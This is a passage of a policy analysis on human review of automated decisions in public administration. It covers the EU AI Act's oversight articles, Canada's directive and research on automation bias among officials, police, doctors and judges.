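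### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mostly concerns the design of the system. In the July 2026 wording on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including the screens and controls, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight would probably not be effective if an official could accept a refusal with one click but had to fill in a four-page form to reject it.

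Under Article 14(2), human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider has to consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use. Foreseeable misuse should include an official accepting every recommendation within seconds, since Polish clerks and Robodebt staff have shown how easily this happens. A provider could guard against this by hiding the recommendation until the official has opened the claimant's documents.

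Under paragraph 3, oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the software (such as an override button), specify measures for the deployer to carry out (such as a weekly check of randomly chosen refusals), or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies. In a benefits office, they need figures for the whole office, broken down by group and compared with previous months, as well as access to individual files. If a software update doubles the refusals of self-employed claimants, an official who handles 15 claims a day may not notice the change from her own cases.

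Human overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives information or recommendations to an official who makes the decision. This is the weakest of the clauses, because being aware of the bias would not have given the Polish clerks more time.

The third ability is to interpret the output correctly. An official who sees a fraud score of 0.8 might think the claimant is 80% likely to have committed fraud. The score may instead mean that the claimant resembles past fraud cases more closely than most claimants do, in which case the true chance could be 5%. The provider has to give the official a way to tell which meaning is correct, which the Dutch childcare reviewers lacked.

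Officials also have the power to decide, in any situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. An official who disregards a score decides the claim without considering it, while one who overrides a refusal replaces it with an approval. Reversal is the hardest to build, because the output may already have had effects. If the software stopped a payment and issued a fraud warning, reversing this should mean paying the missing money and removing the warning from every database that received it.

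Finally, people must be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it in a safe state, with a "stop" button or something similar. A benefits system, unlike a factory machine, has no obvious safe state. If halting the software also halts all payments, stopping it could do more harm than the fault. A better design would keep existing payments running, block new automatic refusals and send those claims to officials. The Act leaves this choice to the provider and the office, so they need to make it before anything goes wrong.

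### The ability to oversee is not a duty to decide

Article 14 describes what human overseers must be able to do, but for most systems it doesn't require them to do it in any particular case. Suppose a housing office's AI decides 2,000 claims a day. A supervisor monitors the refusal rate, reviews 40 randomly chosen decisions, and can reverse any result or stop the system. If she is competent and the tools work, this could satisfy Article 14, even though nobody looked at the other 1,960 claims.

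The draft technical standard on human oversight supports this reading. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German standards body's edition of the draft, has separate sections on continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, retrospective review, and cases where people can't technically intervene in real time. There would be little need for these alternatives if an official had to decide first.

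Canada's rule for Levels III and IV is stricter than Article 14 because an official must make the final decision, but the Canadian text has much less about what the software must show that official. The Canadian rule makes it more likely that the official will look at the file, while Article 14 would help her more if she does.

The housing office would still have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in force. Under the GDPR, a claimant who objects can have a person review her case. The supervisor required by the AI Act might also find an error that affects hundreds of people who never complained.

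### What the public body has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. This directly covers two of the five tests of meaningful review, authority and competence, and Article 14 covers much of a third, information. Time is covered only if "support" includes it, as it surely should, so an office that trains its reviewers well but gives them three minutes per file can still argue that it complies. Protection from penalties for disagreeing is not covered.

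The duty to suspend a system may be the most useful part of Article 26. If a deployer has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider and the authority without undue delay and stop using the system. A well-founded warning from a single reviewer could therefore oblige the deployer to act. But the duty rests on the deployer as an organisation, so the warning still has to reach someone with the power to suspend the system. In the Dutch childcare scandal, many warnings did not reach anyone who could act on them.

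Deployers must also monitor the system, ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. This improves on Canada's daily deletion of Chinook's working material. Six months may still be too short for a claimant who waits eight months for an appeal hearing, so an office would be wise to keep the logs until the time for appeals has passed.

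Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, which reproduces the text of the Act, presents this as a duty for bodies governed by public law. Some private bodies, including those that provide public services, have the same duty. The assessment describes how and how often the public body will use the system, whom the system may affect and harm, how staff will oversee it, and what the public body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. The public body sends the results to the market surveillance authority.

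Like Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, this is a self-assessment before launch. It produces no score or impact level, so an office can't use mitigation points to remove a safeguard. But it also triggers no additional safeguards, and the office doesn't need the authority's approval to go ahead. Its value for human review depends on how specifically the office describes its oversight. The authority would learn very little from "trained staff will review all outputs", but from "four officials will review about 120 refusals a day" it could work out that each official has to handle about 30.

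The July amendment lets offices reuse parts of their data protection impact assessment or refer to them, which saves some copying. But that assessment may not cover how a reviewer deals with a doubtful score, and the office then has to write that part itself. The EU's AI Office, the Commission unit that helps enforce the Act, must supply a questionnaire template.

Article 49 requires public authorities to register their use of an Annex III system in the EU database, and Article 26 forbids them to use one that its provider hasn't registered. The public entry includes a summary of the fundamental rights assessment, so a claimants' group could compare what different cities disclose about their reviewers. Entries for policing, migration, asylum and border control contain less detail and go into a non-public section. This protects investigations but hides the systems from people with especially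 good reasons to worry about them, such as asylum seekers.

Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, with separate rules for the police. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, Article 86 entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. She has this right even if an official made the decision, so it closes much of the gap that Article 15 of the GDPR leaves. For example, if an official refused a woman housing benefit after seeing her high fraud score, she could learn that the score played a part. But Article 86 doesn't entitle her to a new decision, and other laws can restrict the explanation.

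### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) has a much stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their faces, gait or other biometric data with a database. The deployer may not act or make any decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

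The Commission's draft guidelines give examples of what does and doesn't count as remote biometric identification. A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photo in her passport chip only verifies that she is the holder, so the two-person rule doesn't apply. If the gate also compares her face with a database of wanted criminals, it identifies her remotely. Software that follows a man through a station by his red scarf doesn't count, because it uses no biometric data.

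The word "separately" matters a lot. Suppose the software wrongly matches 1,000 people, and each reviewer misses 10% of the errors. One reviewer would confirm 100 false matches. Two reviewers working independently would both confirm only about 10. But if the second saw the first one's answer and copied it half the time, they would both confirm about 55. Even 10 is optimistic, because a close resemblance between two people will tend to fool both reviewers. DIN's draft standard has a section on keeping reviewers independent and another on preventing the software from releasing matches that nobody has reviewed.

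The two-person rule has a wide exception. EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it treats the rule as disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, and governments have the most use for the technology. A second check might be impractical for a patrol pursuing a suspect, but it is much harder to see why a detective who has a week to study a recording couldn't ask a colleague to check the match.

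Two other rules still apply even where a country drops the second reviewer. Under Article 26(10), the police may not take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of "post-remote" identification, which searches recordings. Since February 2025, Article 5 has applied the same rule to live identification in public places, which the police may use only in a few situations, such as a search for a missing person.

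The police also need authorisation, within 48 hours at the latest, to search recordings for a particular suspect. It must come from a court or an authority whose decisions can be independently reviewed. They do not need it to initially identify a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. Suppose a shop camera films a burglar and the software matches the image to a man in a police database. The police may run this search without authorisation, and if national law has removed the two-person check, one officer may confirm the match. She still cannot base an adverse legal decision solely on the software. If she only glances at two similar faces, she probably adds little to the software's match. She should look for other evidence, such as the man's phone records or an alibi.

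### When the duties begin

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them in July, partly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The operative text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July. Articles 14, 26 and 27 will now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027.

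Many systems already in use will have longer to comply. A high-risk system that an agency put into service before that date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed. A housing office that launches a fraud model on 1 November 2027 and leaves its design alone would have 33 months before its reviewers needed the powers in Article 14. An office that launches the same model five weeks later would have to comply immediately. This gives agencies an unfortunate reason to rush systems into service before the deadline. For AI components of the EU's large migration and security databases, such as the Visa Information System, the deadline for older systems is the end of 2030.

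It is less clear whether Article 49, on registration, and Article 86, on the right to an explanation, apply yet. The amendment postponed only the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Both articles are outside those sections, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But both depend on a system being high-risk under Article 6, which the amendment did postpone. A claimant who asked for an explanation today would therefore probably lose, although her argument would have some basis.

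In the meantime, public bodies have a weaker duty under Article 4 to support their staff's understanding of AI. The amendment specifies that they needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. A short online course might satisfy Article 4, but it would poorly prepare staff who will have to overrule fraud scores in 2027.

### The missing standard on oversight

The terms "effectively" and "proportionate" give software engineers very little guidance, so the Act relies on technical standards for the details. Once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. This matters for public systems because most providers in Annex III areas other than biometrics assess their own compliance, without an outside inspector.

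The Commission requested the standards in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed the deadline of April 2025 and a second in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

DIN published a draft of the human oversight standard, prEN 18229-3, in August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft is more practical than Article 14. It covers how quickly a person has to react, what to do when reviewers are overloaded, how to test for automation bias, and what the functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output must do. Testing for automation bias would be a real improvement on the Act, which only requires that reviewers can remain aware of it.

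But the standard covers every sector and is mainly for providers, according to the scope note in BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*. It probably won't settle how many claims a benefits official can properly review in a day.

To speed up the AI standards, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided, as an exceptional measure, to skip the final vote on a draft if its consultation has a positive outcome, and to deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the oversight standard, a serious problem that a welfare agency spotted in the draft could remain in the first edition. In late November, the EU's ombudswoman also asked the Commission to make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

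### Can a supplier design oversight for an office it has never seen?

One objection to the Act is that it asks the wrong party, the supplier, to plan the oversight, and that the public body will treat the supplier's checklist as proof that it has done enough. Suppose a company sells the same benefits software to 40 cities. In one city, an official reviews 25 claims in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, which leaves 18 minutes for each. In another, an official has 60 claims, seven and a half minutes for each, and a manager who counts them. The company can't know this when it designs the review screen. An explanation that takes ten minutes to read would help the first official, but the second wouldn't have time to read it.

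There is a lot of truth in this, but giving the whole job to the public body would be worse. A city can't add an override function to software it doesn't control, or find out what a score means if the supplier never tested it. The supplier also hears from all 40 cities, so it can notice when officials everywhere misread the same warning. Only the city can hire reviewers, reduce their caseload and stop the manager from punishing disagreement. It makes sense for each to answer for what it controls, and an agency that develops its own software has to do both jobs.

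Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 settles how much working time officials get for review. Article 14 lets the provider leave measures to the deployer, and Article 26 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. However, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, so if those instructions specified at least 15 minutes per refusal, the second city would have to hire more people or stop using the system in this way. A provider that writes such a condition makes its own product more expensive to run and may lose the contract to a competitor with vaguer instructions. Cities could prevent this by putting a minimum review time in their tenders, so that every provider has to design and price its system for an official who reads the file.

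## Experiments and field data on human reviewers

The Canadian and EU mandates assume that an official with enough authority and information will notice when software is wrong. Researchers have tested this on civil servants, police officers, bankers, doctors and judges. People catch some errors, especially when they have information the software lacks. They also accept a lot of bad advice, reject some good advice, and follow advice more readily when it matches their prejudices.

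### Green's case against human-oversight policies

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, has made the most influential argument against relying on human reviewers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022), he surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. He argued that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable, giving the public a false sense of security and letting agencies and their suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm these algorithms cause.

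If the second point is right, a weak mandate could be worse than none. Suppose a city wants to use a fraud model that would wrongly flag 2,000 of its 10,000 benefit claimants. The council would probably reject the model if it were fully automated, but might approve it if the city promised that an official would review every flag. If the officials then catch only one wrong flag in ten, 1,800 people will be harmed by a system that the council approved partly because of the promised review.

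Green would replace this promise with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and provide empirical evidence for any human oversight it proposes. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency couldn't adopt the algorithm without approval. For example, a housing office could test its officials on 200 old claims with known answers, including 40 for which the software made a wrong recommendation. If the officials caught only eight of the 40 errors, the office could hardly present their review as a safeguard.

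Shifting the burden of proof to the agency seems right, because a claimant cannot test its reviewers. But a trial before launch may overstate how well the reviewers perform, because they know they are being tested and haven't yet spent a year watching the software get things right. The test would need to be repeated after launch. Democratic approval is no guarantee either, since the Dutch legislature shared the blame for the childcare benefit scandal.

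The arguments from dignity and the right to a hearing don't depend on error rates, so Green's evidence doesn't refute them. A more direct objection to the evidence is that many of the experiments on human oversight use members of the public, recruited online, who judge strangers from a few lines of data. Officials know their field, can often see more of the file and have to answer for their mistakes, so studies of officials and other professionals should count for more.

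### Officials and professionals in experiments

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three Dutch experiments in 2023 that tested for automation bias, the tendency to trust machines too much. Participants assessed teachers using a performance prediction that contradicted other evidence. The prediction came from an algorithm for some participants and from a human expert for others. Participants did not follow the algorithm more often than the expert in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, also found no automation bias.

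The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. Whether the advice came from software or an expert made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show the same pattern, but they took part shortly after the childcare benefit scandal, which the researchers think had made them more aware of discrimination.

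The finding on automation bias is less reassuring than it sounds, because the experiments compared software with a human expert and would find no difference if participants trusted both too much. Participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas the Dutch childcare reviewers couldn't see why the model had selected a file.

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested a realistic mock predictive policing system on Dutch police officers. They report that officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement. This helps when the software is wrong and the officer's intuition is right. But it also means that a fair system won't do much to correct an officer's prejudice, because she will reject the recommendations that conflict with it.

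*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) is a study from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from a generic AI that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. According to the researchers' conference summary, participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

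These professionals were not rubber-stamping the advice, since they departed from it in 45% of cases. But they did not single out the discriminatory recommendations, so their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. An agency that reported a 45% override rate would look diligent even though its reviewers could still be missing discrimination.

The fair AI reduced gender bias in the final decisions but did not eliminate it, because participants' own biases still affected their choices, according to the EU Policy Lab (2025), which ran the study. In later interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted more guidance on when to override. The experiment was about private hiring and lending, and no real applicant lost a job, so results might differ in a benefits office. Still, the participants had relevant experience, and fixing the software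 helped more than having them oversee it.

### Newer studies and language models

Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found a much stronger effect in the United States. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with help from a simulated AI, whose racial biases they had modelled on those of real systems. Without the AI, or with a neutral one, participants chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group, up to 90% of the time.

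The researchers had matched the résumés for quality, which probably explains part of this result. Participants had little reason to prefer any candidate, so a recommendation could easily sway them. Many public decisions also involve closely matched cases. If two families have an almost equal need for one flat, an official who follows a biased ranking won't see anything wrong in either file.

Training doesn't seem to be enough to protect reviewers against errors in AI advice. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for half of the doctors. Those doctors' diagnostic accuracy averaged 73%, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small and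 the cases were artificial, but doctors are highly trained and care about getting a diagnosis right.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

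Mandated review is therefore most useful when the software is poor, and an agency probably shouldn't use poor software at all. As the software improves, reviewers have fewer errors to find and more correct results that they could wrongly change. The meta-analysis mostly covers models that are now obsolete. Current models are far more capable, so reviewers probably lower average accuracy on more tasks today. Even on those tasks, an official may catch a serious mistake in an individual case.

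### Low override rates in Spain

Records from systems in use are better evidence than experiments of what officials do in their ordinary work, but they rarely show whether the official or the tool was right. Catalonia's prison service has used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate, among other things, the risk that a prisoner will commit another violent crime. The result informs decisions on leave and parole. Staff can change it, but Saura and Aragó reported in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* in 2021 that staff did so in only 3.2% of cases.

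Since 2007, Spanish police have used software called VioGén when a woman reports violence by her partner or former partner. An officer answers a set questionnaire, and the software estimates the risk of another attack, which determines how much protection she gets. The officer can raise the risk level but can't lower it. The Eticas Foundation, which examines the social effects of algorithms, reported in a 2022 external audit that officers kept the software's level in 95% of cases.

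Allowing officers only to raise the risk level is sensible, because an unnecessary patrol does much less harm than a missed attack. But it protects a woman only if the officer is willing to disagree with the software. Satariano and Toll Pifarré reported in *The New York Times* in July 2024 on a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom police had assessed with VioGén. The software had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

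That figure is alarming, but it doesn't show how many of the deaths an officer could have prevented by raising the risk level. Most of the women police assess are in the lower categories, so even a fairly accurate tool would put some future victims there. To judge whether officers deferred too much, one would need to know whether what they learned in the interviews pointed to a higher risk. The 95% figure also predates VioGén 2, the revised system that the interior ministry launched in January 2025.

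Both Spanish rates are higher than the 0.58% rate at which Polish clerks changed jobseekers' profiles. None of the three rates alone shows whether staff deferred to the tool or the tool was usually right.

### The wrong scores in Allegheny County

The best field evidence in favour of human review comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Since August 2016, staff on the county's child-abuse hotline have used a score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports to investigate. The score estimates the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. Reports with the highest scores are investigated unless a supervisor approves closing them.

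For a time, the software miscalculated some of the score's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low for some families. Researchers could later work out the correct scores and compare them with the ones staff had seen. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, used this comparison to examine whether staff had noticed the errors.

Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This means they weren't relying on the score alone. If they had been, they would have investigated two reports that both displayed an 8 equally often, even if one should have displayed 16. They weren't ignoring the tool either, because they had changed their decisions after it arrived.

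This result contradicts the broadest version of Green's claim. Staff could do it because they heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so they had evidence that did not depend on the faulty calculation. The result may not apply to an official who sees only the score and the data behind it.

Whether reviewers notice an error also depends on its type. A miscalculated input can produce a score that obviously doesn't fit the family, such as a low number for parents with a long history of serious reports. It is harder to notice that a correctly calculated score gives too much weight to poverty, because similar families get similar scores and none looks out of place.

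Cheng and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of decisions in the same county and found that hotline staff reduced a racial disparity. Following the tool alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the investigation rates for reports about Black and white children. With staff making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, staff said they looked at the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limitations. The smaller gap doesn't prove that each decision was better, but it would be hard to explain if staff had simply followed the tool.

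A randomised trial by Grimon and Mills (2025) also suggests a benefit from combining people with software. It varied whether American child protection workers saw a risk score for a report. Children in the group whose workers saw scores later had fewer hospitalisations for injuries. The trial is particularly valuable because it measured what happened to the children rather than whether workers agreed with the software.

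### Judges who override too much

Letting people override an algorithm can also make decisions worse. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied American judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial and often override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events.

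In another study of bail decisions, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomised trial in which a judge saw a risk assessment in some cases but not in others. Seeing the assessment did not make the judge's decisions on cash bail more accurate, but replacing the judge with the risk score or a language model would have made them worse.

The two studies used different courts, tools and methods, so they can both be right. The most useful finding for an agency is that reviewers differ widely. Under a mandate that requires "a person", the best tenth of the judges and the rest count as equally good safeguards. An agency that recorded what happened after each override could find out whose overrides help and give those reviewers the difficult cases.

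### How routing decides what a reviewer sees

Many agencies save time by sending officials only the outputs that the software marks as uncertain. Even an excellent reviewer can't correct errors in cases she never sees, so the choice of which cases to send can matter more than the choice of reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) tested such a rule with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. The model sorted 1,200 questions that members of parliament had put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, such as health or defence, and Yorke compared its labels with those of human coders.

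A model was given the same labeling task in eight reasonable versions. One included examples, another left them out, and another had the model write out its reasoning before choosing a topic. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions got different labels depending on the version.

Each output also had a score, taken from the probabilities the model assigned to the topic codes at one point in its answer. Yorke applied a hypothetical rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a person. The rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of the outputs, depending on the version. The table shows what this means for a reviewer in two of the eight versions.

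| Version | Outputs flagged for review | Labels that differed from the human coding | Of these, how many a reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, with examples | 36.0% | About 365 of 1,200 | About 239 |
| Reasoning written out before the label | 0.9% | About 378 of 1,200 | About 6 |

If the human coding is correct, a perfect reviewer would raise the default version's accuracy from about 70% to 90%, but would raise the other version's by only about half a percentage point. An agency that switched from the default version to the other would see almost the same accuracy in its tests and much lower review costs, and could easily take this for an improvement.

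An important caveat to the 0.9% figure is that when the model writes out its reasoning first, the procedure may read the score before the final answer, so the score may not measure the model's confidence in its label. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reasoning makes language models overconfident, but an agency could easily make the same measurement mistake without noticing. Yorke did not test reviewers, and the task was sorting parliamentary questions, not deciding claims, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

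Some agencies might instead run several versions of the software and review only the cases where they disagree. In Yorke's experiment, this would have sent 291 questions to a person. It would have missed another 191, where all eight versions agreed on a label that differed from the human coding. The versions all used the same model, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right. Having officials review a random sample of unflagged cases, as German tax offices must, would reveal such errors however confident the software was.

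### Recording a judgement first

Some evidence supports several of the proposed remedies for automation bias, though little of it comes from public agencies. One remedy is to have officials record their own judgement before they see the software's output. Agudo and colleagues (2024) tested this in two experiments in which participants judged defendants with support from a supposed AI. Incorrect support made participants' judgements less accurate, particularly when they saw it before giving their own view.

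Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found a similar result with 199 participants. They compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before accepting advice, such as asking for a decision first or making them wait. These designs reduced overreliance on wrong advice more than the explanations did, but participants liked them less. Participants who already enjoyed demanding thinking benefited most, so the designs may do less for the reviewers who most need help.

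Smaller obstacles can also reduce reliance on automated advice. In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024), people answering questions had to click an extra button to see a language model's answer on some topics. They consulted the model less often, with little effect on their accuracy. But they also changed how often they consulted it on topics without the extra button, so an agency that adds a warning to one type of claim should check whether reviewers start handling other types differently.

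The main objection to having officials record their judgement first is that they do the whole job before the software contributes anything, which removes most of the savings. They may also become attached to their own view. The Dutch police officers already preferred advice that confirmed what they thought, and writing their opinion down might have made them more stubborn. A reasonable compromise would be to require a recorded judgement only for refusals and a random sample of other cases. This would also give the agency a continuous measure of how often its officials agree with the software before they see its answer.

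### Planted errors

The EDPS and the Dutch AP both favour testing reviewers, and the most direct way to do it is to plant wrong recommendations among their files. There is indirect evidence that this could also keep reviewers alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search images for target objects. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reviewers of good software also rarely encounter errors, and planting some makes errors more common. No study of a benefits office has shown that this works for complicated files, which are very different from a quick visual search.

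The planted errors must also resemble the software's own. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a way to measure this for software security, where one AI may write a program and another look for its flaws. The measure is the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors divided by its miss rate on independently planted errors. A ratio of 1 means the checker is equally good at finding both, and a higher ratio means it tends to miss the same things as the system.

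Officials in a housing office might miss 20% of the errors planted to test them but 60% of the software's real errors. If the software made 1,000 errors a year, the office would estimate from the test that officials missed 200, when they actually missed 600. The planted errors may have been obvious, such as an income with an extra zero, while the real errors looked plausible. To measure the real miss rate, the office would need a second team to decide a sample of claims from scratch.

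Ghanem has not tested the measure on people, but argues that a person who reads the machine's output before forming a view is no longer an independent check. This argument fits the results of Agudo and colleagues. An office that plants errors must also make sure that no claimant receives a planted refusal.

### Workload limits and explanations

De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase overreliance, and the Polish clerks named lack of time as one reason for accepting profiles. Lower caseloads would therefore probably help, but nobody seems to have run a trial that varies the time officials have per case and measures how many errors they catch. Without such a trial, an agency has no good basis for choosing between 15 and 30 minutes per case.

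How reviewers use their time also matters. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues asked small groups of computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI's grading of student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI tended to go wrong, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to produce design ideas, so they didn't measure whether these approaches caught more errors.

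A benefits office could apply this by giving officials fewer files and more help choosing which ones to review. But letting officials skip files is risky if the mandate requires an official to decide every case, because a claimant whose file nobody opened has not had a human decision.

Explanations are the most popular remedy but have a poor record. They had no effect on the Dutch police officers' trust in the recommendations. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. This is a particular danger with language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

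Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made checking the answer much easier than working it out alone. An agency's most useful test of an explanation is probably whether it does this. An official cannot check a statement such as "The claimant's pattern of behaviour indicates elevated risk", but she can quickly spot an outdated income figure if the explanation lists each figure and its year.

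### What to put in the log

Logging overrides takes little effort, and Canada's assessment form already gives departments points for it. Some evidence suggests that keeping records could improve review as well as help measure it. Research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues found that people who expect to answer for their decisions show less automation bias. The effect depends on what they have to answer for. Requiring reasons only for overrides would discourage reviewers from overriding, as it did with the Polish clerks.

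A better log would record a short reason whether the official accepted or overrode the system's recommendation, along with how long the file was open, what the official looked at and whether a later appeal changed the result. With several hundred such entries, managers could identify reviewers whose overrides are usually upheld on appeal and reviewers who accept every refusal in 20 seconds.

Such records could also help a claimant who goes to court. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis by Laux and Ruschemeier, explains why it is hard to prove that software unduly influenced a reviewer. This requires knowing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, and for questions of fairness there may be no agreed answer. Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the only workable proof for now. That testimony could be much stronger if the expert had a log of how the agency's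 officials decided similar claims without seeing the software's output.

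## Executive policy and statute as the legal footing of human review

Whether a human review mandate lasts depends partly on who can remove it. Canada's directive is executive policy, so the government it restrains can rewrite it. The United States also relies on executive policy, through memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Quebec, the United Kingdom and the EU have put their rules into legislation.

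| Rule | Who can change it | Who can waive it | Who enforces it | Does a breach undo the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | The Treasury Board | A central review board, at a department's request | The Treasury Board | Not by itself, but a court may find the decision unfair or unreasonable |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | OMB | The agency's own chief AI officer | The agency and OMB | No |
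| Quebec's access act | The provincial legislature | Nobody has a general power to | The province's privacy commission and the courts | Not automatically, but staff must be able to review it |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Parliament, and ministers on some points | Nobody in general, though police can sometimes delay the safeguards | The Information Commissioner and the courts | Not automatically, but the person can obtain human intervention |
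| EU GDPR, Article 22 | The European Parliament and the Council | Nobody, though legislation can authorise automation or restrict the right | Data protection authorities and the courts | It depends on national law |

The last column matters most to someone who has lost a benefit. French law is unusually clear that a solely automated decision without the required notice is void. Under most of the other rules, the decision stands until an official or a judge changes it.

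### The directive's authority

The 2021 text of the directive cites section 7 of the Financial Administration Act as its authority (Government of Canada, 2021). That section lets the Treasury Board act for the cabinet on general administrative policy in the federal public service. Parliament therefore gave the Board the power to make such rules, but it never voted on the directive.

The directive binds departments much as an employer's instructions bind staff. Under the 2023 text from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, non-compliance can lead to any measure that the Financial Administration Act allows and the Board considers appropriate. A separate compliance framework lists consequences for institutions and individuals. The Board could discipline a department that let software refuse claims at Level III, but it doesn't have to. Neither the directive's consequences nor the framework's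 include anything for the people whose claims the software refused.

The Board also has a conflict of interest, because it is a committee of ministers and the departments it supervises report to their cabinet colleagues. It approves Level IV systems before launch, so it might later have to punish a department for running a system the Board had approved. The directive has no outside regulator to enforce it, unlike the GDPR, which data protection authorities can enforce.

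The Treasury Board can amend the directive without a vote in Parliament. In practice the process has been fairly orderly. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* sets out recommendations with draft amendments attached. One amendment made the directive stricter by requiring departments to publish their impact assessments before a system goes into production. But a government that wanted to automate refusals of disability benefits could use the same procedure to delete the rule that a human must make the final decision, though it would face criticism and perhaps lawsuits.

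### What an applicant can do with the directive in court

A department might rate its disability benefit system at Level III, publish the rating, and then let the software refuse 300 claims on its own. A claimant who challenges her refusal in the Federal Court can't win just by citing the directive, because it isn't law in the way a statute or regulation is. She has to use it to support an argument that administrative law already recognises, and there are three obvious candidates.

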